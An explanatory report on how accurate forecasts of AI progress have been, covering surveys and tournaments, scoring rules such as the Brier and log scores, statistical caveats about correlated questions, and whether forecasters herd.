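# How accurate forecasts of AI progress and its effects have been, and whether forecasters herd

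## Who forecasts AI, and what they forecast

AI forecasters predict what artificial intelligence will be able to do, how people will use it and what effects it will have, precisely enough that later events can show whether they were right. Their forecasts range from next year's score on a programming test to the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around such forecasts, but the field is young. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that too few forecasts have come due for anyone to judge calibration, meaning whether, for example, events that forecasters call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

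### The forecasters

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published in one of six leading journals and conferences. The researchers know the technology at first hand but, as Grace and colleagues concede, have no particular skill at forecasting, and a change in the wording of a question could move their answers by decades. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking researchers for predictions hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science, and they asked 4,260 researchers about their attitudes instead. Grace, in *FAQ*, a defence of the 2023 survey's methods, answers that every policy on AI already depends on somebody's guess about the future, so the guesses of many informed people are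 useful even when they are rough.

Superforecasters, by contrast, have a record of accuracy but usually no special knowledge of AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and panels, uses the term for anyone who finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a contest run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, or who did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. Those contests mostly covered short-term questions about politics and economics, and it is unclear whether the skill carries over to a technology without precedent.

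Metaculus is a website that combines probabilities posted by volunteers and publishes the result. Its question on when human-level AI will arrive has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Metaculus users have collectively done well at forecasting near-term events, but they seem unusually interested in AI, which may influence what they expect of it.

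Leaders of AI companies have seen models that outsiders haven't, but they also have an incentive to sound optimistic, because they need to sell shares and recruit staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, leaders like Amodei have been among the most accurate about recent progress but have still expected too much of it.

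Scenario writers tell a story instead of giving a number. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. It follows AI from that year's systems to the automation of AI research. Because a story with dozens of dated events is hard to mark as right or wrong, the group compares the scenario's pace with that of real events. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it estimated that reality was moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

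The sceptics disagree among themselves. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, argues that language models lack things that human-level intelligence needs, such as an internal model of the physical world. Yet he said in 2024 that reaching human-level intelligence would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. That is far sooner than 2060, the middle estimate AI researchers gave in 2022. Others, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubt that firms and governments can absorb AI quickly, however capable it gets. People outside the field rarely publish forecasts, and these studies include the general public mainly as a comparison group.

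### How long before anyone can check

Suppose a test called ClerkBench contains 500 office chores, and the best AI system today completes 31% of them. A test like this, with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring method, is called a benchmark. In a short-run forecast, a forecaster might predict the highest score on ClerkBench's public leaderboard on 31 December next year. The leaderboard and the date make up the resolution rule, which determines the correct answer.

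Suppose five people forecast a year-end leaderboard score as 40, 48, 55, 60 and 85. The median, or middle answer, is 55, while the one high answer pulls the mean up to 57.6. The person who said 55 also gives an 80% range of 42 to 70, meaning an 80% chance that the score will fall within it and normally a 10% chance each that it will fall below or above. The actual score is 68, so the median was 13 points too low and a baseline forecast of "no change" missed by 37. The score fell within the range, but one result can't show whether the range was the right width. A forecaster whose ranges always contain the result is probably making them too wide. Scoring rules assess both accuracy and range width over many questions.

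How accurate a forecast appears depends partly on the rule for settling the question. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the research group Epoch AI reported on forecasts of the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. The score had started at 24.5%, and the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3% and later updated it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6 even though no forecast had changed.

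Researchers also have to decide how to combine many answers into one. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project takes the median of each person's median forecast. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three points, such as the years by which an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. They then fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's points and averaged the curves. The two methods can produce different dates from the same answers.

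Forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenue can be checked within a year or so, but forecasts of AI's effects on work and politics take longer. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in the working paper behind the Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and others about American growth and employment in 2030 and 2050. Official statistics will show whether the 2030 forecasts were right, but not how much of any change AI caused. Some of the forecasts are conditional on AI progressing very rapidly, and nobody will be able to check those if it doesn't.

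Most forecasts put human-level AI further off, and forecasts of catastrophe may be impossible to score. The median researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Another century of survival would not refute that estimate, and nobody would be left to check it after an extinction.

One way around the problem is to ask an intersubjective question, which a panel settles by a later vote. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy people, superforecasters and members of the public. Some of its questions ask panellists to predict what the panel will eventually say, and the answers are easy to misread as the probability of the event. The Institute first reported in *Introducing LEAP*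 that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. It revised the text after readers pointed out that the question had asked what share of panellists would later choose the "rapid" description. Someone quite sure that progress would be moderate, but who expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25%.

### What "human-level" means

Forecasters often call the distant target high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or artificial general intelligence (AGI), but neither term has a settled meaning. Sarma and colleagues list eight current definitions of AGI. Some are based on the work an AI can do, others on how independently it acts or how much it changes the economy. The middle estimates below come from different people answering different questions, so their years can be compared only if the definitions are comparable.

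| Who answered | What has to be true | 50% date | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | autumn 2023 |
| AI researchers, same survey | Full automation of labour: machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply | 2116 | autumn 2023 |
| Respondents to a yearly survey (AI Futures Project) | HLMI: AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 | 2025 round |
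| Metaculus users (80,000 Hours) | AGI: four conditions, one of them on robotics | 2033 | February 2026 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)) | AGI: most panellists agree that an AI on sale beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

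The dates in the first two rows seem inconsistent. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, yet the second date is 69 years later. Both questions asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Perhaps some respondents pictured real workplaces and the time they take to change, or perhaps thinking about particular jobs first made full automation seem harder. Either way, a forecast date for AGI means little without the exact wording of the question.

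The 2050 date in the last row is conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the 50% date would be later.

### Pace, effect and value

How fast AI will advance, how fast it will change society, and whether the change will be good are separate questions. Rapid progress in AI may not change society quickly, though people often assume it will. Sarma and colleagues give the example of American factories, where productivity gains from electricity trailed its adoption by two to four decades. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The main reason to doubt that AI will take as long as electricity did is that software can spread much faster than electric motors.

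The economists in the study by Karger and colleagues gave, on average, a 61% chance that by 2030 AI would at least be able to run semi-autonomous laboratories and finish coding jobs that take a person five days. But their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, only half a percentage point above the usual medium-run official forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it was about how soon such AI would arrive.

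Forecasts of whether AI's effects will be good also vary separately from forecasts of how fast it will progress and how much it will change society. In the LEAP survey of spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts said 2030. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, where electricity scores 8, superforecasters rated AI's expected effect by 2040 at 7.89, slightly below the experts' 8.06. Yet 69.8% of superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, against 57.5% of experts. These views are consistent with one another. The public expected the software milestone later (2037), less change to society (7.25), and was less likely to think the effect on the United States would be positive (42%).

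Researchers can be both hopeful and fearful about AI. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 48% of those who thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Opinion surveys about AI mostly measure value judgments, and their results depend heavily on whom they reach. The Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts and 17% of the American public expected AI's long-run impact to be good. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), the figures were 33% for practitioners and 10% for the public. These are attitudes, so no outcome will settle which is correct. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public disputes over AI risk into the claims behind them, suggests that the disputes in newspapers are more often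 about facts. One dispute about employment came down to whether AI is already displacing workers and whether it will. Few of the disputes in the study were as much about values as about causes.

"Optimist" and "pessimist" are therefore clear only when the reader knows what the forecaster is optimistic or pessimistic about. Someone who forecast a score of 60% when the result was 73% underestimated the pace of AI, whether they hoped for a high score or feared one.

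### Why agreement is hard to read

Forecasters can come to agree without learning anything new about AI. Suppose that, of the five people who gave answers on ClerkBench, the one who said 40 and the one who said 85 see the others' forecasts, feel exposed, and move to 50 and 60. The median is still 55, but the gap between the lowest and highest answers has shrunk from 45 points to 12, and an outsider would conclude that the experts had become much surer. Moving a forecast towards the consensus and away from one's own evidence is called herding.

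Agreement can also come from shared evidence, as when several people study the same trend in test scores and each concludes that it will continue. That is a reason to trust the consensus more, but only up to a point, because they are all relying on the same data. Shared incentives are a third source. The firms that invest most in AI often announce the earliest dates, and Sarma and colleagues warn that in such cases forecasts and spending reinforce each other and do not count as independent confirmation. Elsewhere in the same review, they treat the move towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. That independence is doubtful. Eli Lifland, for example, is a leader of the forecasting group Samotsvety and also worked on the forecasts for *AI 2027*.

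Forecasters' dates move together. *A visualization of changing AI timelines, 2023–2026*, which tracks named individuals, shows only one person moving a date earlier during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed a date moved it earlier. They had all seen the same new models come out in those months, and many could also read one another's forecasts.

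## How a track record is scored

Scores can show whether forecasters were right, but not why they agree. This section shows the arithmetic in full, most of it simple, because AI forecasts go wrong in ways that make forecasters look better or worse than they deserve.

### Scoring a probability

Take a question with a yes-or-no answer. Write *p* for the probability that a forecaster gave to the event, and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the squared gap between the two:

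Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that was certain and wrong scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Researchers average the score over many questions, and some call the average the mean squared error. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = ln(*p*) if the event happened, ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't

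Here higher is better. The best possible score is 0 and all others are negative.

Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the right answer would reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six, which has a one-in-six chance. If the score is simply that probability, someone who honestly says 17% averages 0.72 points a roll, while someone who says 5% averages 0.80. Under the log score, the honest 17% averages −0.45, which is better than 5% (−0.54) or 30% (about −0.50).

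A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score and the log score are both proper. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who believes the probability is *q* but says *p* expects to score *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The choice of *p* affects only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Under the log score, where higher is better, the expected score is *q* ln(*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which rises until *p* reaches *q* and then falls.

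The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of 0% would get a log score of minus infinity. Metaculus prefers the log score because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, though it limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

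Now suppose that A says 10% and B says 25% to the same kind of event.

| | A says 10% | B says 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.81 | 0.5625 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.01 | 0.0625 |
| Log score if it happens | −2.30 | −1.39 |
| Log score if it doesn't | −0.11 | −0.29 |

Suppose forecaster A gives each of a set of events a 10% chance and forecaster B gives each a 25% chance. Each time an event happens, A's Brier score is worse than B's by 0.2475. Each time one doesn't, A's is better by 0.0525. One event therefore offsets about 4.7 non-events, and B scores better overall only if the events happen more than 17.5% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. Under the log score, the break-even point is 16.6%. If the events happened 17% of the time, A would have the better Brier score and B the better log score.

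### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose that 30 out of 100 events happen. C says 30% every time. C is perfectly calibrated, but C's forecasts are no help in deciding which events to prepare for. D says 80% for 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 20% for the other 60, of which 6 happen. D is poorly calibrated, since the "80%" events happened 60% of the time and the "20%" events 10% of the time. Yet D has the better Brier score, 0.172 against 0.21, because D can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasting researchers call this ability discrimination, and the average Brier score splits neatly into parts:

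Average Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often those events happened. It is 0.022 for D and zero for C. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall rate of 30%. It is 0.06 for D and zero for C. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

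A user who knew D's habits could read each "80%" as 60% and each "20%" as 10%, which would improve D's score to 0.15. C's forecasts can't be corrected this way because they contain no information beyond the average. Poor calibration is therefore the easier fault to fix, provided it stays the same from one set of questions to the next.

### Scoring a number

Forecasters of a benchmark score or a company's revenue usually give quantiles. The person who gave ClerkBench a median of 55 and a range of 42 to 70 was stating a 10% quantile of 42, a 50% quantile of 55 and a 90% quantile of 70. The quantile score adds up the distances between these numbers and the result, weighting each distance by whether the result is above or below the quantile. Each point by which the result exceeds the 90% quantile adds 0.9 to the score, and each point by which it falls short adds 0.1. The weights swap for the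 10% quantile, and both are 0.5 for the median. Lower scores are better. The unequal weights encourage honesty, because a forecaster's best choice for the 90% quantile is the number they think the result has a 10% chance of exceeding.

ClerkBench's actual score was 68, so this forecaster's penalty is 2.6 for the low quantile, 6.5 for the median and 0.2 for the high one, or 9.3 in total. Someone with the same median and a range of 50 to 60 would have had a penalty of 15.5, nearly half of it for being too sure that the score would stay under 60. A range of 10 to 100 would also have led to a penalty of 15.5, this time because the range was too wide.

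The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the same job for a whole distribution. It amounts to a long series of yes-or-no questions (will the score be at most 40? at most 41?) with the Brier scores added up:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*y* ≤ *x*])² d*x*

*F*(*x*) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of *x* or lower, *y* is the actual result, and 1[*y* ≤ *x*] equals 1 when *y* is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute difference between that number and *y*.

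This score can also show harm from herding that a median can hide. As one forecast that gives each answer a 20% chance, the five ClerkBench answers (40, 48, 55, 60 and 85) have a CRPS of 9.0, compared with 13 for the median of 55 alone. After the two outliers move to 50 and 60, the CRPS worsens to 10.7, because nobody is forecasting a high score any more. If the result had been 55, the same move would have improved the group's CRPS from 3.2 to 1.7. A single result therefore can't show whether forecasters were right to move closer together.

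Metaculus scores numeric forecasts by the logarithm of the probability density the forecaster put on the exact result. It adds a small uniform density to every forecast so that no miss gets an infinitely bad score. Only the density at the result counts, so forecasters get no credit for putting probability on values close to it, whereas they would under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

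Other graders score calibration and precision separately. In *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, an ecological study, experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The researchers measured calibration by testing statistically whether results fell between the quantiles as often as they should, and precision, which they called "information", by how tightly each expert concentrated probability.

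### Scoring forecasters against one another

An average Brier score of 0.15 might be excellent or poor, depending on the questions. One remedy is to compare each forecast with a fixed baseline. Metaculus does this with its Baseline score, a rescaled log score. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the possible answers gets 0, and a perfect forecast on a yes-or-no question gets +100. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the answer is yes and −132 if it is no.

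The Peer score compares forecasters with each other instead:

Peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of everyone else)

If A and B are the only two forecasters, B's Peer score is +92 and A's is −92 when the event happens, while A's is +18 and B's is −18 when it doesn't. The scores on any question add up to zero. Peer scores remove much of the effect of difficulty because a hard question is hard for everyone. But they measure skill only against the other participants, so if everyone in a tournament underestimates the pace of AI, whoever underestimates it least will earn an excellent Peer score even if their forecasts are badly wrong.

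A good Peer score doesn't prove independent thought either, because a participant can do decently by copying the median of all Metaculus forecasts on a question, which usually beats most of the people whose forecasts go into it. To discourage copying, Metaculus hides the median for an initial period on many tournament questions. A researcher looking for herding would ideally use forecasts from that period.

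### Where scores mislead

Raw average scores from different sets of questions can't be compared, because some questions are harder to predict than others. A forecaster who knows the exact odds will average a Brier score of 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance and 0.25 on coin flips. Scoring forecasters against the crowd's average Brier score encourages them to answer only the questions on which they think they know more than the crowd, according to *Scoring Rules*, an overview on the Alignment Forum. Public commentators have even more freedom, because they choose their own predictions and don't have to mention the ones that fail.

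Timing also affects which questions can be scored. "Will an AI do X before 2030?" can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the deadline. In 2027, nearly all the resolved questions of this kind will be yeses, so a forecaster who said yes to everything will look very accurate. Metaculus deals with this by averaging a forecaster's score over the question's whole planned life and counting the time after an early resolution as zero. Without that rule, participants could game such questions by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later.

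Forecasts made further ahead are also harder to get right. Muehlbacher pointed out, in a comment on an analysis of Metaculus's AI forecasts, that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site. Comparing their final scores with those of ordinary questions would make forecasters seem worse at AI when they might only have been forecasting further ahead.

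A score also needs a sensible baseline. Metaculus says its flat baseline is easy to beat, though nobody beats it every time. In Muehlbacher's example, someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice still does better than a uniform guess on only two rolls in three. For AI, a baseline of "no change" is usually far too weak. On OSWorld it missed by 48 points, almost four times the median forecast's error. Beating it makes the forecasters look good, but extending the previous year's trend would give a more interesting comparison.

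Nobody can score a date that comes without a probability. Suppose two people predict AGI "in 2030". One means an 80% chance by the end of 2032, and the other means 55%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, their Brier scores will be 0.64 and 0.30, but a grader who has only the dates can't tell the two forecasts apart.

Critics can make a related mistake when they score scenarios. Suppose a writer thinks the chance that some event happens is 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the remaining 43% covering later years and the chance that it never happens. The most likely single year, the mode, is 2027, so a writer describing the most likely course of events will set the story then. The median is 2030. If 2027 passes without the event, a critic who reads the story's date as a median will think that something with a 50% chance failed to happen, but the writer gave an 80% chance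 that the event would not happen that year. The writer can still be faulted for repeatedly calling the next year the most likely one, because those forecasts will eventually be wrong too often.

### How many questions are enough

With only 20 questions, one event can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose A gives each event a 10% chance and B gives each 25%. If three of the 20 events happen, A has the better Brier score, 0.130 against 0.1375. If four happen, B does, 0.1625 against 0.170. Even if B is exactly right and such events happen 25% of the time, A will score better on about 23% of such sets of questions. It takes around 90 questions to get that risk below 5%, and many more to compare forecasters whose probabilities are closer together.

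This assumes that the questions are independent, and AI questions mostly aren't. One new model can push up scores on coding, mathematics and computer use within weeks. Anyone who expected a slow year will be too low on nearly all of them, and will really have made one mistake many times over. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent questions:

Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

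Here *n* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between the errors. If *r* is 0.3, then 50 benchmark questions provide about as much evidence as 3.2 independent ones, and 500 provide as much as 3.3. Adding more benchmarks from the same year therefore barely helps. Adding forecasts from different years helps more, especially if AI progress sped up in some of those years and slowed in others. Metaculus gives some highly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments, which keeps them from dominating the ranking but doesn't add evidence.

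A narrow lead in a forecasting contest can be weak evidence of greater skill. In Metaculus's FutureEval contest, professional human forecasters and AI forecasting programs, or bots, answer the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. On the contest's logarithmic scale, that is like giving 50.13% to what happened when the bots gave 50%. The *p*-value was 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time.

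The *p*-value implies a standard error of roughly 3.2 points, so the result is compatible with the professionals being 6.5 points better or the bots being 6 points better. The organisers would need more than a thousand times as many questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.26 points. The contest didn't show that the teams were equal, but it did make a gap as large as the professionals' statistically significant 20.03-point lead in the second quarter of 2025 unlikely. Wilson reports a lead of 1.25 points in spring 2026, and the change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.784).

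Rankings of individuals are noisier still. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. With dozens or hundreds of entrants, some will finish near the top by luck. A forecaster who became famous for one good call on AI has usually been selected in the same way, with no record of how many others tried.

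### Correcting a known lean

If a group's errors have always leaned one way, its next forecasts can be shifted the other way to try to correct for this. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, does this with its expert surveys. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little examined 69 events that would have been bad for democracy and whose outcomes were known. The experts had given them an average probability of 45%, and 22% of them happened.

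The experts' discrimination was much better than their calibration. Only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50% happened, while 13 of the 16 with a median above 75% did. To adjust new forecasts, Little therefore fitted a smooth curve relating the median forecast to how often events with that median had happened. A 70% forecast that Donald Trump would create a board to review generals became 41%, and a 50% forecast that the Senate parliamentarian would lose the job by June 2025 became 14%, but the highest forecasts hardly changed.

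A simpler method has only two settings, δ and γ. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) converts a stated probability *p* to δ*p*^γ / (δ*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ). Changing δ raises or lowers all forecasts, and changing γ makes them more or less extreme. With γ at 1 and δ at about 0.345, the formula turns 45% into 22% and 70% into 45%, which is close to Little's 41%.

| Forecasts of the 69 events | Average Brier score |
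|---|---|
| Individual experts, as stated | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, adjusted | 0.14 |
| Median expert, as stated | 0.17 |
| Median expert, adjusted | 0.10 |

Little compares these with the 0.25 that always saying 50% would score. Always saying 22% is a harder baseline and would have scored 0.17. The individual experts did worse than that, and the unadjusted median only matched it. Nobody knew the 22% in advance, but the comparison shows how much the experts' pessimism obscured what they knew. The adjusted score of 0.10 is probably too favorable, because Little seems to have fitted the curve to the same 69 events used to grade it. The middle of the curve is especially uncertain, because only 13 events had medians between 50% and 75%, where the adjustment made its biggest changes.

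How much the experts overestimated bad events also varied between surveys. In October 2024, they gave bad events an average probability of 44% and only 11% happened, so a correction based on the overall record would have been too small. The outcomes were also correlated, as Little acknowledges, since many of them depended on the same few politicians. And the surveys had asked about only nine events that weren't clearly bad, too few to show whether the experts were pessimistic or expected too many dramatic events of all kinds. That difference affects how to adjust their forecasts of good news.

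Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) still used the adjustment in July 2026, but not for every question. Its 568 experts also made conditional forecasts, including a 27% chance that, if a losing candidate for governor or senator refused to concede, the rightful winner would not be in office by the end of January 2027. The group suspected that this was also too high, but left it unadjusted because it had no past forecasts of the same kind to calibrate against.

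The same restraint makes sense for AI. If a group has underestimated benchmark scores two years in a row, raising its next benchmark forecasts may be reasonable. But two years of correlated results are weak evidence, and the group may already have corrected its error, in which case the adjustment would correct it twice. Raising its forecasts of job losses or catastrophe by the same proportion would have no basis, because a group that underestimates the technology can easily overestimate its effects.

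## Forecasting tournaments that have been scored

Two sets of prize contests from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 have run long enough for graders to compare the forecasts with what happened. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned one, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the other.

### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two test video recognition and whether an image classifier still works on pictures altered to fool it.

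Steinhardt recruited forecasters through Hypermind, which pays them for accuracy. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, but 60 to 70 people shared it over four years, so each person earned an average of about $20 for each year's forecast.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

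The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had not expected MATH to reach 52% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high.

The MATH forecast missed by so much largely because of timing. Google's Minerva model set the 50.3% record on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous best was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high.

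Low pay and a clumsy website explain some of the error. Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which made some ranges too narrow. But Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores, with no such limit. This well-paid group with a good record thought it about 75% likely that scores would still be below 50.3% in 2026. Samotsvety's Eli Lifland entered the Hypermind contest and came 70th of 146. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland calls this slightly above average despite two bad misses, because the crowd had missed badly too.

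Steinhardt then published his own forecasts in July 2022, predicting results for June 2023. A year later, in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) compared them with everyone else's. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. Metaculus users had forecast very similar but slightly higher scores, and Steinhardt judged their forecasts a little better than his.

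The Hypermind forecasters did worse, even though they had an extra month of information. Their range for MATH contained the result, but the MMLU score was far above anything they thought likely. In July 2022 their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models should give about 74%.

Two results can't establish that Metaculus users or Steinhardt are good at forecasting AI progress, as Steinhardt says. The reasons he published with his forecasts provide some further evidence. He correctly expected MMLU scores to rise mainly because companies would build larger models. On MATH, he foresaw most of the sources of improvement but forgot that newer models would also train on more data.

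### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). The experts worked on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons or threats to humanity in general. The 172 questions ranged from benchmark scores in 2024 to the chance that humanity dies out by 2100.

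The tournament had four stages, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the merged groups debated and forecast again. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, after a last round of revisions.

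The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates, but that doesn't work for 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For the long-run questions the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts and so also gives them a reason to herd. The idea is that if everyone else is trying to be accurate, the best guess at their answer will be close to the best guess at the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute says that reciprocal scoring has tracked accuracy on short-run questions, but whether it does so over decades is unclear.

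Participants could also win prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better. The organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would either persuade one another or show exactly where they disagreed.

### Four questions about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the questions were about what AI systems could do. Besides MATH and MMLU, they covered QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for secondary-school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

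| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Product of the four | 0.0031% | 0.20% | 65 |

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI on all four questions, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. On average, the experts had assigned a probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

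The last row is the product of the probabilities, which is the right way to combine them if the questions are independent. Someone who initially trusted both groups equally would then have reason to favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

But the four questions were correlated, as AI questions usually are. Anyone who learned in 2023 that MATH scores had beaten expectations should have raised their forecasts for the other three. Multiplying the original probabilities treats the results as independent.

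At the opposite extreme, an AI able to win Olympiad gold would certainly have reached the other three scores as well. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of Olympiad gold, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. The experts' advantage would be 3.7 to 1 instead of 65 to 1. In a rough middle case with a correlation of 0.5, by the formula for the effective number of questions, four questions provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and the advantage is about 5 to 1. That is still evidence for the experts on AI, but modest evidence against them could outweigh it.

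There were also few AI experts. Hadshar reports that nine forecast the date of advanced AI and five forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists. If similarly few answered the benchmark questions, one or two people with high expectations could account for much of the lead.

Steinhardt had found the same order in 2023 by a different method. The XPT had no questions about that year, so he used Metaculus's newer forecasts for 2024 in place of results. From these he calculated the probability that scores would exceed each group's 95th percentile, which should happen 5% of the time. The probability was about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters, and 15% and 30% for the AI experts. He ranked Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind's forecasters.

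Before the discussions began, the superforecasters were much further off. Their first forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%, because many had not allowed for Minerva. The experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva, which Google announced close to the first deadline. Keeping up with the news is part of expertise, but it is a different advantage from understanding where AI is going.

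### All 38 questions

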